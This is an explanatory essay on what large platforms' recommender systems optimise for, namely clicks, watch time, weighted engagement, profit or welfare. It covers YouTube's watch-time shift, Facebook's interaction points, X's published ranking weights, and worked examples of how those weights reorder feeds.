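# What large digital platforms are optimising for: clicks, attention, engagement, surveillance, profit or welfare

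## What it means for a platform to optimise for something

Large digital platforms, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search, are online services that choose which items made or sold by others to show each of their many users. They do this with a ranking system, or recommender, which is software that scores the available items for each user and puts them in order. Optimising this system means adjusting it to increase some quantity, called its objective.

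People disagree about what platforms optimise for. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute holds that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement (recorded actions such as clicks, replies and viewing time) and return visits, because these figures represent attention that they can sell to advertisers. Writers in Lawfare, drawing on long experience, question the assumption that companies tune ranking for engagement to increase profit. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "optimise", since different teams in one company optimise for several things at once and over different periods.

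### How a ranking system builds a feed

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual steps in a recommender, drawing on company posts, technical papers, journalism and leaked documents. The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500. It has to be quick, so it uses rough methods, such as taking recent posts from accounts the user follows or running a smaller copy of the main prediction model.

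For each remaining candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely this user is to click, like, reply, share and so on. A scoring formula turns those estimates into one number. On most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

The weights set how much each action counts, and further terms can push down items that look like spam or poor journalism. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. Finally, the platform places advertisements, selected by a separate ranking system, between the other items. Monetisation can also affect the list before this step. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender design, lists it among the aims companies pursue in re-ranking.

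The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed follows this outline closely. Its model predicts fifteen actions. These include blocking, muting and reporting an author, which all carry negative weights. Filters run before and after scoring, another step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and a separate module places the advertisements.

Some companies are now merging the stages. *TGR* (2026) describes the staged pipeline as the industry's common blueprint for a decade and criticises it because engineers optimise each stage separately, which leaves the stages with mismatched objectives. At the streaming service Yandex Music, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (*Gryphon-v2*, 2026) replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two rankers with a single model. The model still predicts several scores for each track and uses a weighted sum of them, with fixed weights,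 to set the final order.

### Four places where an objective can sit

A company may want revenue, loyal users and a good name, but software can't use these goals directly to choose between two videos. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that companies use engagement instead. They can't trace how showing one post affects long-term revenue, but they can record the user's reaction to it within seconds. Companies therefore work through a chain of stand-ins for their goals, and any of four points in that chain might be called "the" objective.

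Engineers train the prediction model to forecast replies accurately. An accurate model would be equally useful in a feed meant to provoke replies and in one meant to avoid them. The scoring formula determines which kind of feed it is, through the sign and size of the weight on replies. Managers use launch metrics to decide whether to release a change, and team goals to judge whether a team has had a good year. The company's financial aim, usually revenue or profit, underlies all of these.

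In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, written after a workshop with staff from seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) set out a similar ladder of four things that "platforms maximize X" can mean. Their ladder leaves out the training target and splits the managers' level into launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks, and team goals, which cover six to twelve months. Companies check progress on team goals against a "holdback" group of users who do not receive the new features.

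These levels can differ within one firm. At Yandex Music, one part of the model is trained to predict the next track, another is trained to reproduce the scores of a larger model that needs too much computation to run live, and Lipkina and colleagues report success as a 1.41% rise in active users. None of these is revenue. *OneRanker* (2026), a paper on Tencent's advertising recommender, describes the misalignment between users' interests and business value as a core difficulty, so its engineers treat the two as separate. An engineer who says a feed optimises for accurate predictions and an investor who says it optimises for advertising revenue may both be right.

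An objective set at one level can also shape the objectives at other levels. Jonathan Stray gives an example in the Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions", which he presented as good for well-being. Facebook surveyed a panel of users about what they found meaningful, trained a predictive model on their answers, and used its predictions in ranking the feed. Each step replaced a vaguer goal with a more measurable one. Stray found no public account of whether anyone's well-being improved.

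### Tests, launch metrics and guardrails

Companies decide on most changes by A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe one at Microsoft's search engine Bing in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such tests. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements, and more than six months later a developer tried it on a random share of users. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

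A launch metric has to move within a week or two and still indicate long-term results. Profit is a poor guide to the long term, the same authors argue, because a company can raise it temporarily by raising prices. Bing instead weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user, the number of separate visits each person makes.

Companies also set guardrails, which are limits that a change may not break however much it improves the main metric. In an example from Bing (2013), adding extra links inside advertisements raised revenue but made user metrics worse. Bing kept the links but showed fewer advertisements per search. Together, the two changes had a neutral effect on users and still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year.

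Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes a rule under which the company releases a change only if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail metric stays within a set margin, no metric shows evidence of deterioration, and the test passes quality checks. Unlike a goal, a guardrail gives a team no reason to do better than it requires. Each added guardrail makes approval harder. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten, so Spotify designs its tests to make such a change more likely to pass each one.

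### Six candidates and one small feed

Six answers recur in the debate about what platforms pursue. Each has at least one form that a company could measure.

| Candidate | What would grow | A measurable form |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Decisions to open an item | Clicks divided by times shown |
| Attention | Time spent looking or listening | Minutes per user per day |
| Engagement | Recorded actions of every kind | Weighted sum of likes, replies, shares and viewing time |
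| Behavioural data | Records that help predict what people will do | Gain in predictive accuracy from the added records |
| Profit | Revenue minus costs | Advertising revenue per user, less the cost of serving them |
| Welfare | How well off people are | Willingness to pay, reported well-being, or ratings given on reflection |

The categories overlap. Clicks and viewing time both count as engagement, and a company can value clicks, attention, engagement or surveillance as a means to profit. But software that ranks items can order them differently depending on which goal it optimises for. In an invented feed with five items and one user, expected minutes are the chance that she clicks on an item multiplied by the time she would then spend on it, and the rating is what she would give the item in a survey the next day.

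| Item | Click probability | Expected minutes | Reply probability | Ad revenue (cents) | Survey rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity teaser | **30%** | 0.3 | 1% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Concert recording | 8% | **2.4** | 0.5% | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Political quarrel | 15% | 0.9 | **9%** | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Mattress review | 10% | 0.8 | 2% | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| Guide to mending a tap | 6% | 0.6 | 3% | 0.1 | **4.6** |

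A different item ranks first in each column. The teaser gets the most clicks but the fewest minutes and the lowest rating, because people open it and leave. The guide to mending a tap is rated highest and has the fewest clicks and the least revenue. Behavioural data has no column because a record's value depends on how it improves later predictions.

In the same feed, the scoring formula affects the ranking separately from the predictions. Suppose the score is the click probability plus a weight times the reply probability. With a weight of 1, the teaser scores 0.31 and the quarrel 0.24. With a weight of 5, the quarrel scores 0.60 and the teaser 0.35. Somebody who changes only the weight can therefore move a political argument to the top of the screen for the same user, with the same predictions.

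### When a proxy stops working

Most of these measures are proxies, which people count in place of something they cannot count. Harry Shum, then Bing's head of research and development, wrote when introducing Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists, and that once the learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of proxy strongly influences the results people see.

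This danger is usually called Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *PROXIMA* (2026) gives an example from online tests, in which clickbait raises the click rate while satisfaction falls.

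Bing produced the most striking case by accident. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. Both figures were measures by which Bing's leaders judged progress. The team's remedy was to take the number of searches apart:

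searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

More sessions per user suggests that satisfied people are coming back. More searches per session often means that they are struggling, so a platform should want fewer, as long as people still find their answer. The total number of searches per user combines these two measures, so it can rise because search has got worse. A bug that has this effect is easy to recognise and reverse, but a deliberate change that does the same may not be. Greg Linden (2012), who had worked at Amazon, recalled that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests there and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were hurting both customers' happiness and revenue.

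How badly a proxy fails depends partly on how common extreme errors are. Each item's score is its true value plus some error, so when a system picks the highest score out of many thousands, the winner may be excellent or may have an unusually large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error, stricter selection on the proxy remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, stricter selection first stops helping and then does harm, because the true value of the selected items starts to fall. A measure that sorts ordinary items quite well can therefore be misleading at the top of the list, which is the part people see.

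Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Feeds* that ranking also gives creators a reason to shape their work to draw more engagement. This may change the relation between engagement and quality that held when engineers chose the ranking weights.

### What a company gives up

An observer cannot tell whether a company is pursuing clicks, revenue or satisfaction while all three rise together. If two goals conflict, the objective is the one the company protects, and how much of the other it gives up shows how much it values that objective.

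In the invented feed, a company that has two places to fill and looks only at revenue picks the mattress review and the concert recording, which earn 2.1 cents and have an average rating of 3.45. If the company insists on an average of at least 3.5, its best choice is the review and the guide to mending a tap, which earn 1.6 cents, so the guardrail costs it half a cent. A limit of 3.4 would have cost nothing, and an observer could not have learned anything about the company's priorities from it.

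Facebook has protected engagement in one case and accepted less of it in another. According to Narayanan, the company trained models to recognise posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". The first model suppressed such posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook released a weaker version. Stray cites Facebook's own estimate that changes it made to its video product in late 2017, in the name of time "well spent", cut time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

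Neither case alone establishes Facebook's objective. A company may accept a loss this quarter because a better product may keep more people for longer. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Cunningham and colleagues observe that companies also make concessions to satisfy regulators, advertisers or app stores. The test works best when it covers a long period and someone has recorded the reason for the decision.

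Judging a company's goals by what it gives up works worst for harms that spread beyond the individual user. An A/B test compares people who received a change with people who did not. Narayanan argues that if the change damages public debate, both groups live with the damage, so the test may show no difference. A company that relies on such tests may not learn of the harm, so the fact that it gave nothing up to prevent it is weak evidence of what it would have chosen had it known.

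## Attention: clicks and watch time as the objective

The case that platforms optimise for attention rests on the idea that attention is scarce, which predates the platforms. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that a world rich in information is short of attention, just as a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce, because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. In extracts reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist (2015), he adds that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

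Anyone who gathers scarce attention can sell it. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in his 2016 book *The Attention Merchants*, traces this trade back to the cheap New York newspapers of the 1830s, which depended on advertising. Television networks later sold "eyeballs", and according to the think tank American Compass, television first led people to call the audience the product. *The Attention Economy*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, applies the idea to social media. It argues that each app competes with other apps and with its users' friends, hobbies and sleep, because more time in the app means more advertisements to sell and more data for holding people's attention.

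This can happen without anyone at the company wishing users ill. The platform earns money from an extra minute of use, while any harm falls on the user. A company that doesn't try to capture that minute may lose it to a rival. American Compass reports that from 2011 to 2020 the average American's daily use of digital media rose from 200 minutes to almost 500, while use of television, radio and other traditional media fell from 450 to about 300. The gain was about twice the loss, so digital services also took time from other activities, unless people were using both kinds of media at once.

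Simon thought a management information system should aim to cut the time a manager must spend receiving information. By that standard, a feed should reduce the time people need to spend on it, which conflicts with the business goal of increasing watch time.

### Why clicks reward misleading headlines

The simplest way to measure attention is to count clicks. Engineers take past impressions (occasions when the platform showed an item to a user), label each one 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and train a model to estimate the probability of a click. The platform then ranks items by that probability. But people decide whether to click before they have seen the article or video, so clicks reflect how attractive the headline and picture were. Even a perfectly accurate model can therefore give a high score to an article that delivers less than its headline promises.

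Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) explains that clickbait posts drew many clicks, so the ranking system showed them to more people and placed them higher. But when the company surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article.

YouTube had the same problem earlier. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, gave an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then keep trying other videos. The system counted each click as a success even when the video disappointed the viewer, much as Bing's faulty search results had raised the number of searches.

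### YouTube changes to watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to argue that, other things being equal, they should aim to increase watch time. According to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, he needed six months to win the argument. YouTube announced the change in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which compared ranking by clicks to recommending television shows by how many people had briefly flipped to them. YouTube would still consider clicks but give more weight to time watched.

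YouTube switched from optimising for views to optimising for watch time on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Creators called to ask what had broken. One, who had quit his job to make what Goodrow called misleading videos, said he could no longer pay his mortgage. Business Insider reported that just as many people kept visiting the site and that watch time rose significantly. YouTube's willingness to accept the drop is good evidence that views were no longer its objective. It is weaker evidence that the company was willing to give up revenue, because longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements.

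YouTube told creators later that year that the new target also favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. Some creators had been shortening their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others had been lengthening them to gain more watch time. YouTube warned both groups that the tactic might not work. In October it extended the change to its search results and summed up its tests as "less clicking, more watching".

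That autumn YouTube's managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. The Information put this at about 20% of all the time people spend watching television, and reported that managers told staff the target would matter more than other metrics, including revenue. (Dinzeo's 2026 trial report, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates the goal to 2013.) YouTube reached it in October 2016, according to Bloomberg. YouTube's public explanation, in *You know what's cool?* (2017), was that watch time was a better sign than views of whether someone had really enjoyed a video.

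The Information described the goal in an article about YouTube's revenue falling short of forecasts. Putting watch time ahead of revenue might well cause such a shortfall, but so could growing competition, which the article's headline also mentions.

### How the model learned expected minutes

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube's engineers needed to estimate how many minutes of viewing each impression would produce. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how they did this by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

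Logistic regression estimates the odds of an event, meaning its probability p divided by 1 − p. If users click on k out of N similar impressions, ordinary training leads to odds of k/(N − k). Covington and colleagues instead gave each clicked example a weight equal to its watch time, Tᵢ, and each unclicked example a weight of 1. For a group of impressions to which the model assigns the same p, training then minimises

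loss = −(ΣTᵢ) × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives

odds = E(T) / (1 − k/N)

Here E(T) is the average watch time per impression, with unclicked impressions counted as zero, and k/N is the click rate. If the click rate is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan et al., 2022) sets out this approximation and puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%.

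Invented numbers show how good the approximation is, and when it fails. Both videos below produce 200 minutes of viewing from 1,000 impressions.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Learned odds | True minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely clicked | 50 | 4 | 200/950 = 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Often clicked | 500 | 0.4 | 200/500 = 0.40 | 0.20 |

For the first video the error is about 5%. The second gets nearly twice the score of the first for the same amount of viewing, so at high click rates the method still favours videos that attract clicks. If every video plays automatically, N − k is zero and the odds are undefined. *CREAD* (2024), a paper on predicting watch time, rules the method out for short-video services for this reason.

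Ranking by expected minutes demotes the worst clickbait. In the invented feed of the previous section, it moves the celebrity teaser from first place to last. But a tempting headline still helps, because expected minutes rise with the chance of a click. In *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm*, Wilson used click data that YouTube began to release to creators in 2018, and found that click rate was by far the best predictor of a new video's views. Part of that link is arithmetic, since a higher click rate produces more views from the same number of impressions. The finding therefore doesn't establish that YouTube's ranking system favoured clickbait.

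### Facebook's corrections

Facebook adjusted its ranking to counter clickbait. In 2014 it began measuring how long people stayed away after clicking a link, on the theory that readers who came straight back had not found what they wanted. Digiday objected that this might punish publishers who deliver news efficiently, since readers who get the facts in a few seconds also come straight back. Another update in 2015 considered time spent reading inside the feed, even by people who did not like or comment (Fortune, 2016).

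In August 2016 Facebook began judging the headlines themselves. Its researchers sorted tens of thousands of them by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article and whether they exaggerated, two tests quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *You won't believe what Facebook is doing to clickbait headlines*. They used the results to train a model, and Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) warned publishers who relied on such headlines to expect a smaller audience. This method can catch a misleading headline even when readers stay on the page, and it doesn't penalise an honest article that takes ten seconds to read. But it depends on Facebook's definition of clickbait, so publishers may find new tricks that the definition doesn't cover.

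### What video services say in 2025 and 2026

YouTube no longer describes watch time as its goal. In February 2026 Goodrow, by then a vice president of engineering, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed their services to encourage compulsive use. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told the jury, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). He said YouTube aimed to give people the most value, and that a lot of scrolling would mean the recommendations were failing. The plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that made viewer engagement a priority, and pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price.

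Goodrow had a legal and financial interest in this answer, but YouTube had been moving away from plain watch time for years. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. YouTube has also used satisfaction surveys to decide which minutes to count. OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026) summarises the company's position in September 2026, which was that no single metric decides how a video does. YouTube considers click rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys together, and weighs them differently for each person and device.

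In practice, YouTube still describes success in terms of viewing. Southern (2026) reports in *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views* that YouTube's Todd Beaupré credited a redesigned homepage with increasing engagement with long videos, even though it showed fewer videos at once. YouTube states on a help page that it orders suggested videos by how likely viewers are to watch them next.

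The best public evidence of what short-video services optimise for is technical research, which still treats watch time as central. The next video plays without a click, so viewing time is the main sign of whether someone wanted to watch it. Raw seconds are a poor way to compare videos of different lengths, because a person who gives up on a one-minute video after 20 seconds has watched for longer than one who finishes a 15-second video. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares several corrections. One divides viewing time by the video's length, and another ranks it against viewing times for videos of similar length. This research deals with predicting watch time, so it doesn't show how much weight a service gives to watch time when it sets the final order of videos.

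### Do minutes measure what anyone values?

Minutes differ in value to the people who spend them. YouTube concedes this in a post on its recommendation system, with the example of someone who stays up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) puts a related problem in mathematical form. The expected watch time for a video of a given length is a mixture:

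E(watch time) = P(interested) × E(time if interested) + P(not interested) × E(time if not interested)

Suppose a viewer has a 30% chance of being interested in a video, and would watch for 50 seconds if interested or leave after 10 seconds if not. The expected watch time is 22 seconds, 7 of which come from the chance that the viewer isn't interested. A system that rewards total time rewards those 7 seconds too. An interested viewer may also later regret some of the time spent watching. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argue that clicks and time spent are only weakly correlated with what users care about, although they later added that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was quite weak.

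Advertisers don't value all minutes of watch time equally either. YouTube says many refuse to appear beside "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, so the company loses revenue each time someone watches one. A service that maximised only total watch time would ignore this loss.

Defenders of watch time reply that it is a more demanding test than a click, because a viewer has to keep giving up time after seeing what the video contains. Over a longer period, it may also count against poor material. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. The effect is small, and the figure is the company's own. It also concerns videos that put viewers off, so it is weak evidence about videos that people binge on and regret. More seriously, Bloomberg's 2019 investigation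 found that executives intent on viewing time were unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings about extreme and misleading videos.

Total watch time can also rise while people leave. If 1,000 users watch for 40 minutes a day, the total is 40,000 minutes. If 200 quit and the rest increase their viewing to 55 minutes, the total rises to 44,000. Average time per user rises by a larger percentage, and it would rise even if nobody watched more, if the lightest users were the ones who left. A company can guard against this by also tracking retention, the share of users who come back. Goodrow's team made a similar check in 2012, when it looked at the number of visitors as well as the minutes they watched.

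None of these objections rules out attention as the company's overall aim. A platform may stop ranking videos by minutes watched because satisfied viewers return for years and watch more in total. Its engineers would then be optimising for satisfaction while its managers optimised for attention, and their choices would differ only where a change made people happier but led them to watch less over the long run.

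## Engagement: a weighted sum of predicted reactions

Viewing time is the natural measure for video, but people respond to short posts in many other ways, such as liking, replying, sharing and complaining. Engagement is therefore a broader answer to what platforms optimise for. On this view, whatever executives say in public, the objective is the scoring formula itself, a weighted sum of predicted actions, because the ranking system favours the posts with the highest scores and someone at the company chose how much each action counts.

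X offers the best test of this view. In March 2023, when it was still Twitter, it became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

### How one weight changes the order

The 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75, and a report about −369, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. In August 2026 X published new weights, which reduced a reply to 5.0 and left reposts and likes unchanged.

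Two invented posts show what such a cut can do, if we ignore every action except these three.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.124 | **0.090** |
| B | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.010 | **0.155** | 0.070 |

With the 2023 weights, post B comes first because replies contribute 0.135 of its score of 0.155. Lowering the reply weight to 5.0 puts post A first because of its advantage in likes and reposts. The posts tie at a reply weight of about 8.3.

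### X's weights in 2026

In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system, built around a model based on the Grok language model. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In notes to the May release, X explained that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, so that the model learns what is relevant from each user's past likes, replies and shares. The weights are therefore one of the few ways people at X still shape the feed directly. The May notes included the formula and the actions it counted, but omitted the weights.

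X added the weights to its public repository on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same main values. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the agency Foreground Digital (2026), has the fullest list.

| Predicted action | Weight | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 | 40 |
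| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Sharing through X's share button | 2 | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opening a link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Opening a photo or video, watching a video of at least ten seconds, or clicking a quoted post | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 | 0.008 |
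| Visiting the author's profile | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. X added a note to the code the next day to explain this, because many users had read the last line to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov relays X's explanation that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score. If post A had a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a report, it would lose 0.023 and fall just behind post B.

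Each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital describes, so the weights don't rank X's priorities. Copying a link has a high weight partly because few people do it. A tiny weight can still matter if the prediction it multiplies is large. If the model expresses viewing time in plain seconds, a predicted stay of ten seconds adds 0.04, almost as much as post A gains from its 10% chance of a like.

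X has lowered the reply weight in general but raised it for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces a feed request through the code, reports that X adds 15 to the weight in these cases, which brings it to 20. If posts A and B both met this condition, B would rank above A, with a score of 0.22 to A's 0.15.

After computing the sum, X makes several adjustments that are not part of the weights, each of which can change the order of posts. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts she follows. If post A came from an account she doesn't follow and post B was an original post from one she does, A's score would drop from 0.090 to 0.0675, slightly below B's 0.070. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third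 about 44%, with a floor of 25%. X may also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. Finally, X gives up some predicted engagement to make the selected posts less alike.

The weights have already changed. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the releases, reports that by early December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of a weighted sum unchanged. Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86.4 in August to 78.7 in December, even though its raw weight became more negative.

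X has also started to label posts that press people to reply, share or click. According to its description of the reply label, X doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks posts with that label. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because the final switch is missing from the public code. If it is, X is protecting its measure from creators who have learned to prompt replies that people didn't particularly want to write.

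### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

X's files contain weights but no record of how managers argued over them. Leaked Facebook documents do record such arguments about the 2018 change, when Zuckerberg made "meaningful social interactions" the goal for product teams. He said publicly that the feed would show more from friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The Wall Street Journal, which reported on the documents in September 2021, found that Facebook also had a motive it had publicised less. Employees were worried because people had been commenting and posting less.

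Facebook turned the goal into points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The company then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. The points had a reasonable basis, since comments from friends are probably a better sign of a meaningful exchange than likes, but a long comment earned 30 points whether it was affectionate or furious.

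Soon after the change, Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared material. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks on opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. An A/B test on viewers can easily miss this kind of change in what creators post.

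Facebook's managers made partial fixes. In spring 2020 the company stopped ranking civic and health posts higher when its models predicted they would start long chains of resharing. Staff proposed extending this change to other subjects, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

The company was also slow to change the weight on anger. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a Washington Post investigation of the weights, based on internal documents and interviews with employees. From 2017, an angry-face reaction counted as much as five likes, as did the other emoji reactions. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.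 People then saw less misinformation, and their overall activity did not fall.

Removing the weight on anger did not reduce activity, so the decision reveals little about Facebook's priorities beyond the fact that the company took years to try it. Zuckerberg's decision not to extend the resharing change reveals more, because he was protecting the metric despite a known harm. By 2020 Facebook was pursuing the points for their own sake, even where they conflicted with well-being, which he had given as the reason for them.

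TikTok uses the same kind of formula with viewing time as an explicit term. A company document that The New York Times obtained in 2021 gave a simplified version:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a probability, E is an expected amount and V is the value TikTok assigns to each action. The document did not give these values, but it described TikTok's ultimate goal as adding daily active users, which the company pursued through retention and time spent. So TikTok's engineers treated the weighted sum as a means to that goal.

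### When likes stand in for replies

Facebook and X both tried to improve their feeds by changing weights. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) argue that weighted sums have a weakness that no choice of weights can fix, because a post with enough likes can make up for a lack of replies. Under the 2023 weights, an invented post with no chance of a reply, a 27% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a repost would score 0.155, the same as post B. Li and Gao call this exchange of likes for replies at a fixed rate "engagement fungibility". A predicted like was worth 1/27 of a predicted reply in 2023 and a tenth in August 2026. They also prove that any formula with fixed rates orders posts exactly as some weighted sum would, because in both cases the sets of predictions with equal scores form parallel planes.

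They argue that this matters because likes and reposts take one click, while replies and quotes take thought. To see which posts benefit, they used 40 million posts about the 2024 American election and labelled posts by the credibility of the websites linked in them. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts, and 46.4% for high-credibility ones.

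Li and Gao could not change X's feed, so they simulated it. They trained a smaller version of X's 2023 ranking model to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes, and drew 2,500 posts of each kind. The simulation turned each post's score into a number of exposures and generated reactions from the predicted probabilities. They set its parameters so the number of replies matched the real data, and ran each scoring formula 100 times with everything else fixed. As a check, they compared the simulated exposures with the impressions X had recorded. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of exposure in the simulation and 20.6% on X.

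Their preferred alternative is a gate that reduces a post's whole score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes:

gated score = S × σ((R − θ) / s)

S is the ordinary weighted sum, R is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. With the August weights, θ = 0.035 and s = 0.01, post A (R = 0.02) keeps 18% of its score and ends with 0.016, while post B (R = 0.05) keeps 82% and ends with 0.057. B moves back to first place without any change to the weights.

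In the simulation, the gate moved exposure away from low-credibility posts, while halving the reply weight moved a little towards them. Li and Gao also tried 2,083 sets of weights, about three quarters of which shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. Removing likes and reposts from the sum produced only 6.9% of the gate's effect. The best set produced 74.6%, but it ranked posts by predicted quotes alone, which no platform is likely to accept. The August 2026 weights made no significant difference and left the order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The cut in the reply weight can reverse a pair such as A and B, but it rarely did so in their sample, probably because posts that attract likes usually attract replies too.

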